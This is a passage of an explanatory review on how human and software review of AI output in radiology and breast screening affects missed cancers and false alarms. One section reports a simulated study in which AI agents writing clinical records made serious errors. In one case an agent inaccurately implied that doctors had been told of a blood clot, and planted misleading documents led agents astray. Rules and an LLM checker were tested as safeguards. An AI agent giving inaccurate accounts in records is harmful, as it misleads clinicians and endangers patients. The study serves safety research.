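The AI flagged many cancers that the human readers had not, partly because it flagged more women overall. Arbitration prevented the recall of roughly 3,900 healthy women in the AI group, but it also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancer. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and 52 of these cancers were found only at the next screening round.

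Many of those 93 cases were not clear failures of arbitration. Experts had marked the position of the tumour in 84 of them, and in 36 of the 84 the AI had pointed to the wrong place. These 36 count as AI detections when results are counted by woman, but an arbitrator who examined the spot the AI marked could reasonably have dismissed it. In 24 others, the AI had marked only the tumour and the arbitrators still did not recall the woman, which is better evidence that human review dismissed correct warnings.

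### A radiologist who reads after the AI

Some workflows give the second reader the final say and have no arbitration. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested one in Strasbourg using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI tool, Breast-SlimView, first marked suspicious areas independently.

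Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with a first reader's marks in view. They could accept a mark, dismiss it or add a new one. For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose the AI as first reader in about half of the cases and a radiologist in the rest. In about half of the cases, also chosen at random, they told the second reader whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist. All marks appeared as plain boxes, so their style did not reveal the source. The four second readers judged both breasts of each woman, for a total of 1,760 double readings.

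| What the first reader did | Readings | Second reader was right | Second reader was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 | 201 |
| Detected a cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| Correctly called the breast normal | 998 | 943 | 55 |

The second readers caught 38% of the misses and 49% of the false alarms. They also dismissed 13 correct detections and added 55 false alarms, so misses fell only from 52 to 45, while false alarms fell from 394 to 256.

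If the misses had been independent, both readers would have missed the cancer in about six readings. Both missed it in 32, which gives a correlation of about 0.61 between their misses. Every second reader saw the first reader's marks, so the experiment cannot show how much of that correlation came from the marks and how much came from cancers that were hard for both readers to detect.

The AI's false alarms give some evidence that it and radiologists find the same images difficult. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of those on benign masses. A benign mass can look much like a tumour, so it may mislead both the AI and the radiologist.

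The second readers were more sceptical of the software than of their colleagues. After allowing for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague (odds ratio 2.14), mainly because second readers corrected more of the AI's false alarms. They corrected an AI error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the marks came from AI, and in 13.6% when they did not.

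But final accuracy was lower with AI first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%. The AI started with many more false alarms than the human first readers. Its specificity was 71.5%, compared with their average of 84.5%, and the second readers raised it only to 79.5%. A stricter threshold might have narrowed that gap, though it would probably have led to more missed cancers.

The difference in sensitivity is more worrying, because the AI and the human first readers began almost level, at 83.6% and 84.3%. After the second reading, sensitivity was 85.2% with AI first and 90.7% with a human first. Second readers dismissed 13 correct detections, all of them from the AI. If the two groups had equal numbers of cancers, about 27 readings ended in a miss with AI first and about 17 with a human first, so the 13 dismissals would be enough to explain the gap of about 10. The scepticism that helped second readers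 reject the AI's false alarms may also have led them to reject some of its correct detections.

The experiment provides only weak evidence of how often this would happen in a clinic. Nearly two in five of the women had cancer, the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the study tested one tool at one threshold. Even after the researchers adjusted for the low rate of cancer in ordinary screening, the readers would have recalled 17–21% of women, compared with about 4% in the English data. Some of the paper's totals also do not match. The table implies that the two readers agreed in 84.0% of readings, but the text gives 86.6%. The paper lists the software's maker, Hera-MI, among the authors' affiliations.

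### When the AI calls in a second expert

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram. DeepHealth, which sells screening software, has a workflow that brings in a second person for selected scans. The first radiologist reads the scan with the AI's marks in view. If the radiologist does not call the woman back but the AI rates the scan as suspicious enough, a breast specialist looks at it. The company calls this a Safeguard Review.

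McCabe and colleagues evaluated this workflow in a July 2026 paper. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that the 60 general radiologists detected 3.76 cancers per 1,000 scans before they used the workflow and 4.99 with it. The 35 breast specialists detected 4.76 with the same workflow, which was not a significant improvement on their earlier rate. The general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%. On these figures, about one in 11 of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis.

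The study is much closer to ordinary practice than the Strasbourg experiment. It covered more than 577,000 mammograms at 109 sites, according to the company's announcement, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026). But it compared two periods instead of assigning women at random. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance* dates the earlier scans to September 2021 through May 2022 and the later ones to August through December 2022. Other changes between those periods could have affected the results.

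The radiologists also got the marks and the Safeguard Review together, so the higher detection rate does not show how much the second expert contributed. Hall reports that the researchers had no data on interval cancers and thought that awareness of the Safeguard Review might have affected recall rates. A radiologist might recall fewer doubtful cases if a specialist will check them anyway, or recall more to avoid being corrected. In either case, the second check would have changed the first, even though it came later.

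An earlier project listed by DeepHealth provides some separate evidence on the specialists' contribution. In that project, a specialist reviewed 2,296 scans that the AI had flagged and the first radiologist had not recalled. The reviews found 41 more cancers, or one for every 56 scans.

The yield was lower where two people had already read each mammogram. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, AI selected about 2,600 scans for an extra review after double reading. These reviews led to 70 more women being recalled and 24 more cancers being detected, or one cancer for every 109 reviews. The thresholds and the women differed between the studies, but a second human reader should leave fewer cancers for the extra review to find.

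Unlike ordinary double reading, a Safeguard Review has the weakness that the specialist sees only scans the AI has flagged. In the concurrent reading example, a perfect specialist could find the cancers in the 2.7 patients whose flags the reader wrongly rejected, but would never see the scans of the 6 patients whose cancers both the software and the reader missed.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, then discussed suspicious cases with a programme director. The software could add a case to that discussion, and the radiologists saw its output only then. If the software missed a tumour, two radiologists had still checked the mammogram without its influence.

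### Whether software can give a second opinion

The philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Under this rule, a doctor can rely on their own judgement if the software confirms it, and another human gives a second opinion if the software disagrees.

The rule saves a great deal of work because colleagues review only disputed cases. But it treats agreement as confirmation, and the strength of that confirmation depends on how the agreement came about. If the reader in the example forms an opinion before seeing the software's result and does not revise it, the rule sends 19 of the 100 ill patients to a colleague and lets through 3 whose illness both the reader and the software missed. If the reader sees the result first, the rule lets through 6 such patients. The rule would also have closed the Seoul case without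 a colleague's review.

Software could still be a better second reader than a colleague if its blind spots differ more from the first reader's. Warren's results partly support this. Two human readers both failed to flag 44.3% of the cancers, whereas a human reader and the AI both failed to flag 34.6%. Some of that difference must come from the AI flagging more cases overall. In Strasbourg, the radiologists were more likely than the AI to miss subtle asymmetries between the breasts, and the AI rarely missed very early cancers confined to the milk ducts. This is more direct evidence of different blind spots, although it comes from few missed cancers.

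Wadden (2024), in *Naming and Diffusing the Understanding Objection in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the human must be the second reader so that institutions do not start deferring to the machine. In the Strasbourg experiment, humans read second and had the final say on every scan, yet they repeated 32 of the 52 misses made by human and AI first readers. Reading second gives radiologists authority over the result but exposes them to the first opinion. Reader-first review would keep that authority and give the hospital an independent first opinion.

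## How the form of the review changes what it catches

"Human review" of AI output can mean very different tasks. A radiologist may search a whole X-ray and record an opinion before opening the AI result, check a spot that the software has marked, or sign a report that the software has written. A hospital could enter any of these in its hazard log as human review. Unlike checking a marked spot, however, searching the whole image can reveal a tumour that the software missed.

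### Reading before the AI or alongside it

In reader-first review, the radiologist records her opinion before seeing the AI output, then looks again wherever the two differ. If she has recorded a mass and the software outputs "normal", she knows one of them is wrong and checks the mass again. In concurrent reading, she sees the output as she reads, so the "normal" may stop her from noticing the mass at all, and then no disagreement prompts a second look.

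*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two procedures directly, but used X-rays of dogs. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays and recorded which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

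| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The two rows on correct answers cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed its flags more often, including the false ones. The difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong is small enough to be due to chance. The two groups also reported almost the same share of unflagged findings, so the experiment gives little evidence that reader-first review catches more of the AI's misses.

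Reader-first review was not much slower, contrary to what the researchers had expected, but speeds varied so much between radiologists that the experiment could have missed a real difference. The reader-first group also spent little time on the AI output after answering, and changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Based on the paper's percentages, the AI had flagged roughly 450 findings that these radiologists had not reported, and they accepted 47, about one in ten. Almost half of all the AI's flags were false, so many of the flags they ignored were false too, but they must also have ignored some correct ones.

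This matters for the example of 10,000 scans, in which reader-first review had the fewest misses, 5.7 compared with 8.7 for concurrent reading. The example assumed that readers accept 97% of correct flags, including most of those for cancers they had overlooked. If they accepted only one in ten of the flags for overlooked cancers, they would miss 10.8 of the 12 cancers that only the software found, plus the 3 that both missed, for a total of 13.8. That is only slightly fewer than the 15 misses without AI. In the example, reader-first review beats concurrent reading only if readers accept more than about half of the flags for overlooked cancers.

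The veterinary radiologists in the reader-first group seem to have found the tool a nuisance. They called it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it much lower for speed. *Who Goes First?* compares reopening a finished reading to resuming a task after an interruption.

Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's advice gave radiologists almost no protection against wrong advice in an experiment led by Pesapane, in which researchers secretly shifted some of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiologists who saw the wrong advice before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they formed an opinion first, they abandoned a correct one for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The first figure may include mistakes they would have made without any advice, so the true difference could be even smaller.

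The two groups of radiologists reacted very differently to being contradicted. This is a guess, but the reason may be that moving a mammogram up or down one category is quick and feels like a minor correction, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to go back through a form with 33 findings. Either reaction would defeat the purpose of reading first, because readers gain nothing from the AI if they never revise and give up their independent opinion if they revise too readily.

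If readers record an opinion before seeing the AI output, a hospital can ask why they changed it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI output and gave reasons for their changes. Some changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may have felt reassured without looking again.

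Studies of human patients' CT scans don't establish which procedure is faster. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of lung nodule detection, some of which used older software. AI support raised sensitivity with both procedures. Reader-first review added an average of 78 seconds per scan and concurrent reading saved 11, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for concurrent reading ran from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes added. A European guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster and slightly less accurate, but notes that results vary.

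### What a record and a box change

Between September 2020 and January 2022, researchers in Rhode Island tested whether small changes in presentation affect how often radiologists follow wrong AI results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from real AI programs but that the researchers had made up. Twelve were wrong: four patients with cancer had a "normal" result, and eight without it had an "abnormal" one. In one of these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would be deleted from the patient's file. In the other two, they said the results would be kept. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious region on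 each "abnormal" film. One radiologist realized that the AI results were made up, so the findings, published in 2023, cover the other five radiologists.

| | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | False alarms when the AI result was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same films) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

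Wrong AI results caused many errors in every version, and the changes in presentation prevented only some of them. Deleting the results reduced false alarms and boxes reduced misses, but the effects of deletion on misses and of boxes on false alarms could be chance. Five radiologists reading four films give only 20 readings, so the drop in misses from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

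The boxes helped even with misses, which is odd because a film with a "normal" result had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on the "abnormal" films and left the radiologists more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

The effect of keeping a record is easier to explain, since radiologists may hesitate to contradict the AI if a lawyer could later find the disagreement on file. Two readers in the aneurysm experiment gave a similar reason for following up marks they doubted. Deleting the results would be a poor remedy, though, because a hospital needs them to work out how often its readers correct the AI.

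Pesapane's team also tested heatmaps, which colour the areas of the image that most influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiologists with heatmaps followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases when they saw the advice first and 17.2% when they saw it second, about half as often as without heatmaps. The least experienced radiologists improved most.

These sessions also came last. Another reason for caution is that the researchers created the errors by altering the AI's recommendations. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered analysis, they may have pointed towards the right answer even though the recommendation was wrong. When a real tool misses a tumour, its heatmap will probably miss it too.

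### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

A warning is the easiest safeguard to add, and some evidence suggests it helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with non-clinicians. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. Both the disease and the AI were fictitious, and the AI kept making the same kind of mistake.

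The first experiment involved 175 university students. One group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. The first two groups had the same information, but the group that learned the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and was less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later, when classifying pictures without it. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

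The third experiment added a group who worked without AI. People who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than this group, even though the task was easy and the AI's mistakes were noticeable. The warning reduced the harm from the biased tool but did not remove it. There was no significant difference between false alarms and misses in the experiments.

Radiologists may respond differently. They can use their expertise to judge the AI's output, but they would also see the same warning thousands of times a year. The closest evidence from clinicians is the Strasbourg experiment, in which second readers corrected more AI errors when they knew the marks came from AI.

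### Thresholds, percentages and time pressure

Most detection tools calculate a score and raise a flag when it passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the tool misses less disease and raises more false alarms. Taib and colleagues recommend calibrating thresholds with human readers in mind, because the AI's misses were its most harmful errors in their experiment. They used only one threshold, so they did not test whether changing it would help.

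In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle next to any finding that scored at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of the findings that scored just under 60% and 48% of those that scored just over. The AI's confidence was almost the same in both cases, so the triangle probably accounts for most of the jump. In the reader-first group, the share reported rose from 25% to 40%.

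In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* (2023), Dratsch proposed showing a percentage to stop people from following a flag uncritically. The veterinary radiologists give us a reason to doubt this would work, because they had the percentages in front of them and still responded to the triangle. None of these experiments tested the same output with and without a percentage, so the proposal remains untested.

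None of these studies gave some readers less time or a heavier workload than others. A press release from the software company Harrison.ai, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), cites research that links long shifts and high reading volumes to more errors, but that research concerns reading in general. The Rhode Island radiologists often took part on days set aside for research or administration, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. A rushed radiologist probably catches fewer AI errors, but how many fewer is unknown.

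### Signing a report that software wrote

Some newer tools draft the whole report in full sentences. The draft is ready when the radiologist opens the scan, and the radiologist compares it with the image, edits it and signs. This is concurrent reading, but the radiologist has much more to check because the draft also describes everything the software classified as normal.

A draft report for the 65-year-old man with the mass in his right lung might describe the heart and ribs correctly but leave out the mass, which is an *omission*. It might add fluid around the lung that isn't there, which is an *invented finding*, often called a hallucination. Or it might put the mass in the left lung, which is a *wrong-side error*. The radiologist can check an invented finding or a wrong-side error by looking at the part of the image the draft describes, but every sentence in a draft with an omission can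 be true, so the radiologist has to search the image to find what is missing.

An omission can be hard to notice because the rest of the report still reads well. The instructions for a test set in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) call for removing a finding important enough to affect the patient's care, and require that the report "still read naturally and coherently" afterwards. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident writing makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

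Omissions are also common. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers rated chest X-ray reports written by AI and by radiologists. The readers noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and false findings in 11.3%. The radiologists' reports were slightly better, at 17.8% and 9.7%.

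The same imbalance appears when software only has to rearrange text. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model copied finished reports into templates. Among the 100 weakest results, the main error was incomplete copying in 63 and invented content in four.

It is less clear whether people find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, argues that omissions may be harder to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They caught only a quarter to a third of each, so most of the planted errors would have reached the patient.

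*For the record* reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may have worked so well because someone checking a dictated note can compare it with the recording or with their memory of what they said. A radiologist who opens an AI draft before studying the scan has nothing of her own to compare it with. She could read the scan first, but she would then lose some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

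Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* describes five radiologists who read 758 chest X-rays, taking 34.2 seconds on average without an AI draft and 19.8 seconds with one. They also detected some abnormalities better with the drafts, so the drafts did not simply make them careless.

The most reassuring evidence comes from live use. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* followed radiologists in a 12-hospital US system from November 2023 to April 2024. Colleagues rated a sample of the final reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) says that the radiologists worked faster and that clinical quality did not decline.

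This is good evidence that drafts did not make reports worse overall, at least for plain X-rays. It doesn't show how many of the drafts' errors remained in the reports radiologists signed, because drafts can prevent some mistakes while causing others. Measuring that requires either deliberately planted errors or the draft, the final report and a reliable diagnosis for each patient. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) planted one to three errors in half of its simulated drafts, but it had only three readers, too few for a dependable catch rate. The Singapore study of AI-drafted reports did not assess accuracy. The share of a draft's omissions that radiologists miss on review is therefore still unknown.

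Companies are nevertheless bringing these tools closer to the US market. The FDA has granted a Breakthrough Device Designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (June 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software in November.

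A designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and faster review. It is not a clearance, and a hospital cannot treat it as evidence that the tool is safe. Harrison.ai states in its announcement that its software "has not been cleared or approved by the FDA" and that only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation.

The company also reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study and contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. If those figures are right, the drafts could help many patients. But they measure benefits, and a risk assessment also needs to count the findings that radiologists would have reported on their own but leave out after reading a draft.

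### Checking the software with more software

If people let many errors through, a second program might catch some of them. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI *agents*, programs that look up records and write entries by themselves. The agents worked in a simulated radiology department with invented patients. They recorded whether someone had passed on a finding, prepared case summaries for cancer specialists and updated follow-up plans. They worked only with text, not images.

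Most cases came in two versions, one with a believable but misleading document, such as a letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Six AI models worked through every case under three levels of protection. The first level had only basic permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules, such as the rule that a cited report must exist and belong to the right examination. The third also had a language model check each entry against the records before the system saved it.

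The agents made a serious error in 19.4% of runs with permissions only, 16.7% with the rules and 13.2% with the rules and the checker. Together the two safeguards prevented about a third of the serious errors, though the reduction seen with the rules alone could be due to chance.

In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had told the patient's doctors. The agent's summary said someone had passed on a different finding, from an X-ray the day before, which could have made it seem that the doctors knew about the CT result. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to report the clot.

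With both safeguards, the system blocked 595 entries, 404 of which would have been acceptable. The agents could revise and resubmit, so the false blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks they completed. If a radiologist had to review each block, about two out of three would waste her time, and she might start approving them without much thought.

A checker could also have the same weaknesses as the program it checks. Partly for this reason, Eminovic and colleagues chose a checker from a different model family than the agent they used in development. A candidate from the same family had missed a contradiction in a trial case, though one case is weak evidence. When they later replaced the checker for two of the agents with a larger model from another company, serious errors did not fall, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a modest improvement.

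The misleading documents may have been a bigger problem than any similarity between the models. With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of runs that included such a document still ended in a serious error. The agents had usually opened the document whether or not they made a mistake, and 58% of their seriously wrong statements cited it as the source. The checker read the same records, so a convincing false letter could mislead it too, much as two radiologists can miss the same faint tumour.

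*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models reviewing clinical notes were much better at judging what a note contained than at noticing what it lacked. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including different prompts and several votes per note, but none made the models reliable enough to use on individual notes.

Tests of report-checking software can also leave out the errors that matter most here. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (2026) used real errors from a hospital's records but excluded reports that had to be compared with the image, and wrong diagnoses that doctors had revised. A program that does well on the remaining errors may be good at spotting a contradiction between "left" in one paragraph and "right" in the next, but it would still pass a draft that omits the 65-year-old man's mass unless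 it also analysed his X-ray.

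## Screening with fewer human readers, or none

Double reading in breast screening takes up a lot of radiologists' time, even though about 97% of mammograms are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software. A programme can save time by replacing one of the two readers with software, and can save more by letting software report the least suspicious mammograms without a human reader.

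If a screening programme goes from two readers to one, a radiologist still looks at the images of a woman whose cancer the software misses, but there is no second reader who might have disagreed and sent the case to arbitration. If the programme goes from one reader to none, nobody can notice the tumour before she is sent a normal result. Most women at screening have no symptoms that would prompt them to go back to their GP, so the cancer may not be found until she notices a lump or is invited to her next screening.

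The review article *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that the most common design replaces one radiologist with software and leaves disagreements to a human arbitrator. In other designs, the software closes the lowest-risk cases by itself. The share of cases it closed ranged from 20% to 70%.

### One radiologist instead of two

The strongest evidence on using fewer readers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first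 Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on the images.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. The number of readings fell 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

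Interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result, are a better test of whether single reading is safe than the detection rate, because the software could find extra cancers while the lone radiologist misses others. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval's upper end, an 18% increase, is just below that limit. The trial therefore makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline.

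Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. Together with the interval cancers, those percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the two years afterwards. The other 65 all count equally towards sensitivity. Some would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they did not need.

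The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48). These counts are reassuring, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* quotes Gommers: "Our study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI."

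ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, shows more directly what a programme gains and loses when software replaces one reader. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and a Lunit AI tool read the mammograms of 55,581 women, each without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with the AI output in view and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then compare what different combinations of readers would have found.

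Screening with all three readers led to 269 cancer diagnoses. The two radiologists flagged 250 of these, and one radiologist and the software flagged 261. Replacing the other radiologist with the software would therefore have lost eight cancers that only that radiologist flagged and gained 19 that only the software flagged.

The replacement would also have sent 21% more mammograms to discussion, 4,972 instead of 4,104. Recalls would still have fallen by 4%, because the radiologists in the discussions dismissed most of the software's false alarms. For every 100,000 women, a programme would save 100,000 readings and hold 1,562 more discussions. This would save a lot of work even if a discussion takes much longer than a reading, but it depends on people who are good at rejecting false alarms. In the London data that Warren and colleagues analysed, arbitrators also rejected many of the cancers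 that only the AI had flagged.

### Studies of mammograms that nobody needs to read

The ScreenTrustCAD researchers also calculated what would have happened if the software had been the only initial reader. It would have flagged 246 of the cancers, four fewer than the two radiologists did, and recalls would have fallen by 47%. But 23 women whose cancer a radiologist had flagged would have received a normal result.

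The fall in recalls may not carry over to a real AI-only programme. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that when only the software had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists in the discussion tended to dismiss the flag because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Without those two readings, they might have recalled more healthy women, and perhaps found more cancers.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, the largest of these studies, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. PRAIM compared mammograms that at least one of the two radiologists had reported using Vara's software with mammograms that neither had. The software tagged 57% of all mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious mammograms normal, the software showed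 an alert and marked the suspicious area. This is reader-first review, and Vara calls it the safety net.

After statistical adjustment, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the "normal" mammograms, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues found that this had seriously distorted the comparison and changed their analysis to correct for it. Bunk is also a co-founder of Vara.

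| | MASAI | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 55,581 | 461,818 |
| Design | Randomised | Paired: radiologists and AI read the same mammograms | Observational |
| Radiologists per mammogram | One or two | Two, with rare exceptions | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.5 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with AI and without | 22 and 20 (interim) | 28 and 29 | 37 and 38 |
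| Interval cancers per 1,000, with AI and without | 1.55 and 1.76 | The design does not allow a comparison | Not in the 2025 results |

The ScreenTrustCAD figures with AI are for one radiologist plus the software. In all three studies, at least one human reader examined every woman's mammogram.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Compared with screening without AI, detection would have been 16.7% higher, only slightly less than the 17.6% increase with human readers, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

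But that comparison combines the loss from unread mammograms with the gain from the safety net, whose accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A programme could keep the alerts and still have people read every mammogram. Compared with that programme, one without readers for the "normal" mammograms would have missed the 20 cancers they found among 154,891 of them, or about one in 7,700.

Even this may be too low, because the radiologists in the AI group could see the tag, which may have made them less attentive. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. At the higher rate, the AI group's radiologists would have found 36 cancers instead of 20.

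Another plausible explanation is that radiologists who noticed something odd on a "normal" mammogram switched to the usual viewer, which had a better zoom, and so moved those cancers into the comparison group. The counts are also small enough that chance could explain much of the difference. Still, a hospital that wants to know what its readers add should not measure only readers who already defer to the software.

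A Spanish trial called AITIC came closer to testing mammograms that no radiologist reads. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the trial included 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, software classified low-risk cases as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This cut the reading workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

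However, each examination also had standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, an account by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software. Two radiologists could therefore still find a cancer that the AI strategy missed. This was a sensible way to protect the women, but it meant AITIC did not observe what happens to patients when human readers are removed.

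### Why 99.8% can be a poor score

Companies and researchers often cite a high negative predictive value to justify having no human read the scans that AI labels "normal", but a high value means little when disease is as rare as it is in breast screening. If 0.6% of women have cancer, a tool that labels every woman healthy has a negative predictive value of 99.4%, so any useful tool must score between 99.4% and 100%.

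Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared a commercial AI system with the original radiologists' reports on 26,693 standard digital mammograms. The system rated each mammogram as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) gives the sensitivity and recall rates, which the table applies to 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

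| Reader | Sensitivity | Women flagged | Cancers missed | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that calls everyone healthy | 0% | 0 | 60 | 99.4% |
| AI, flagging elevated risk only | 74.4% | 1,400 | 15 | 99.8% |
| AI, flagging intermediate risk too | 94.0% | 4,180 | 4 | 99.9% |
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 720 | 7 | 99.9% |

When the AI flagged only elevated-risk mammograms, its negative predictive value was 0.1 percentage points below the radiologists', but it missed more than twice as many cancers. Milch and colleagues concluded that AI could safely sort out negative mammograms. That conclusion is much easier to defend for the more cautious setting, which would leave 58% of mammograms unread and miss four cancers among them, than for the elevated-risk setting, which would leave 86% unread and miss 15.

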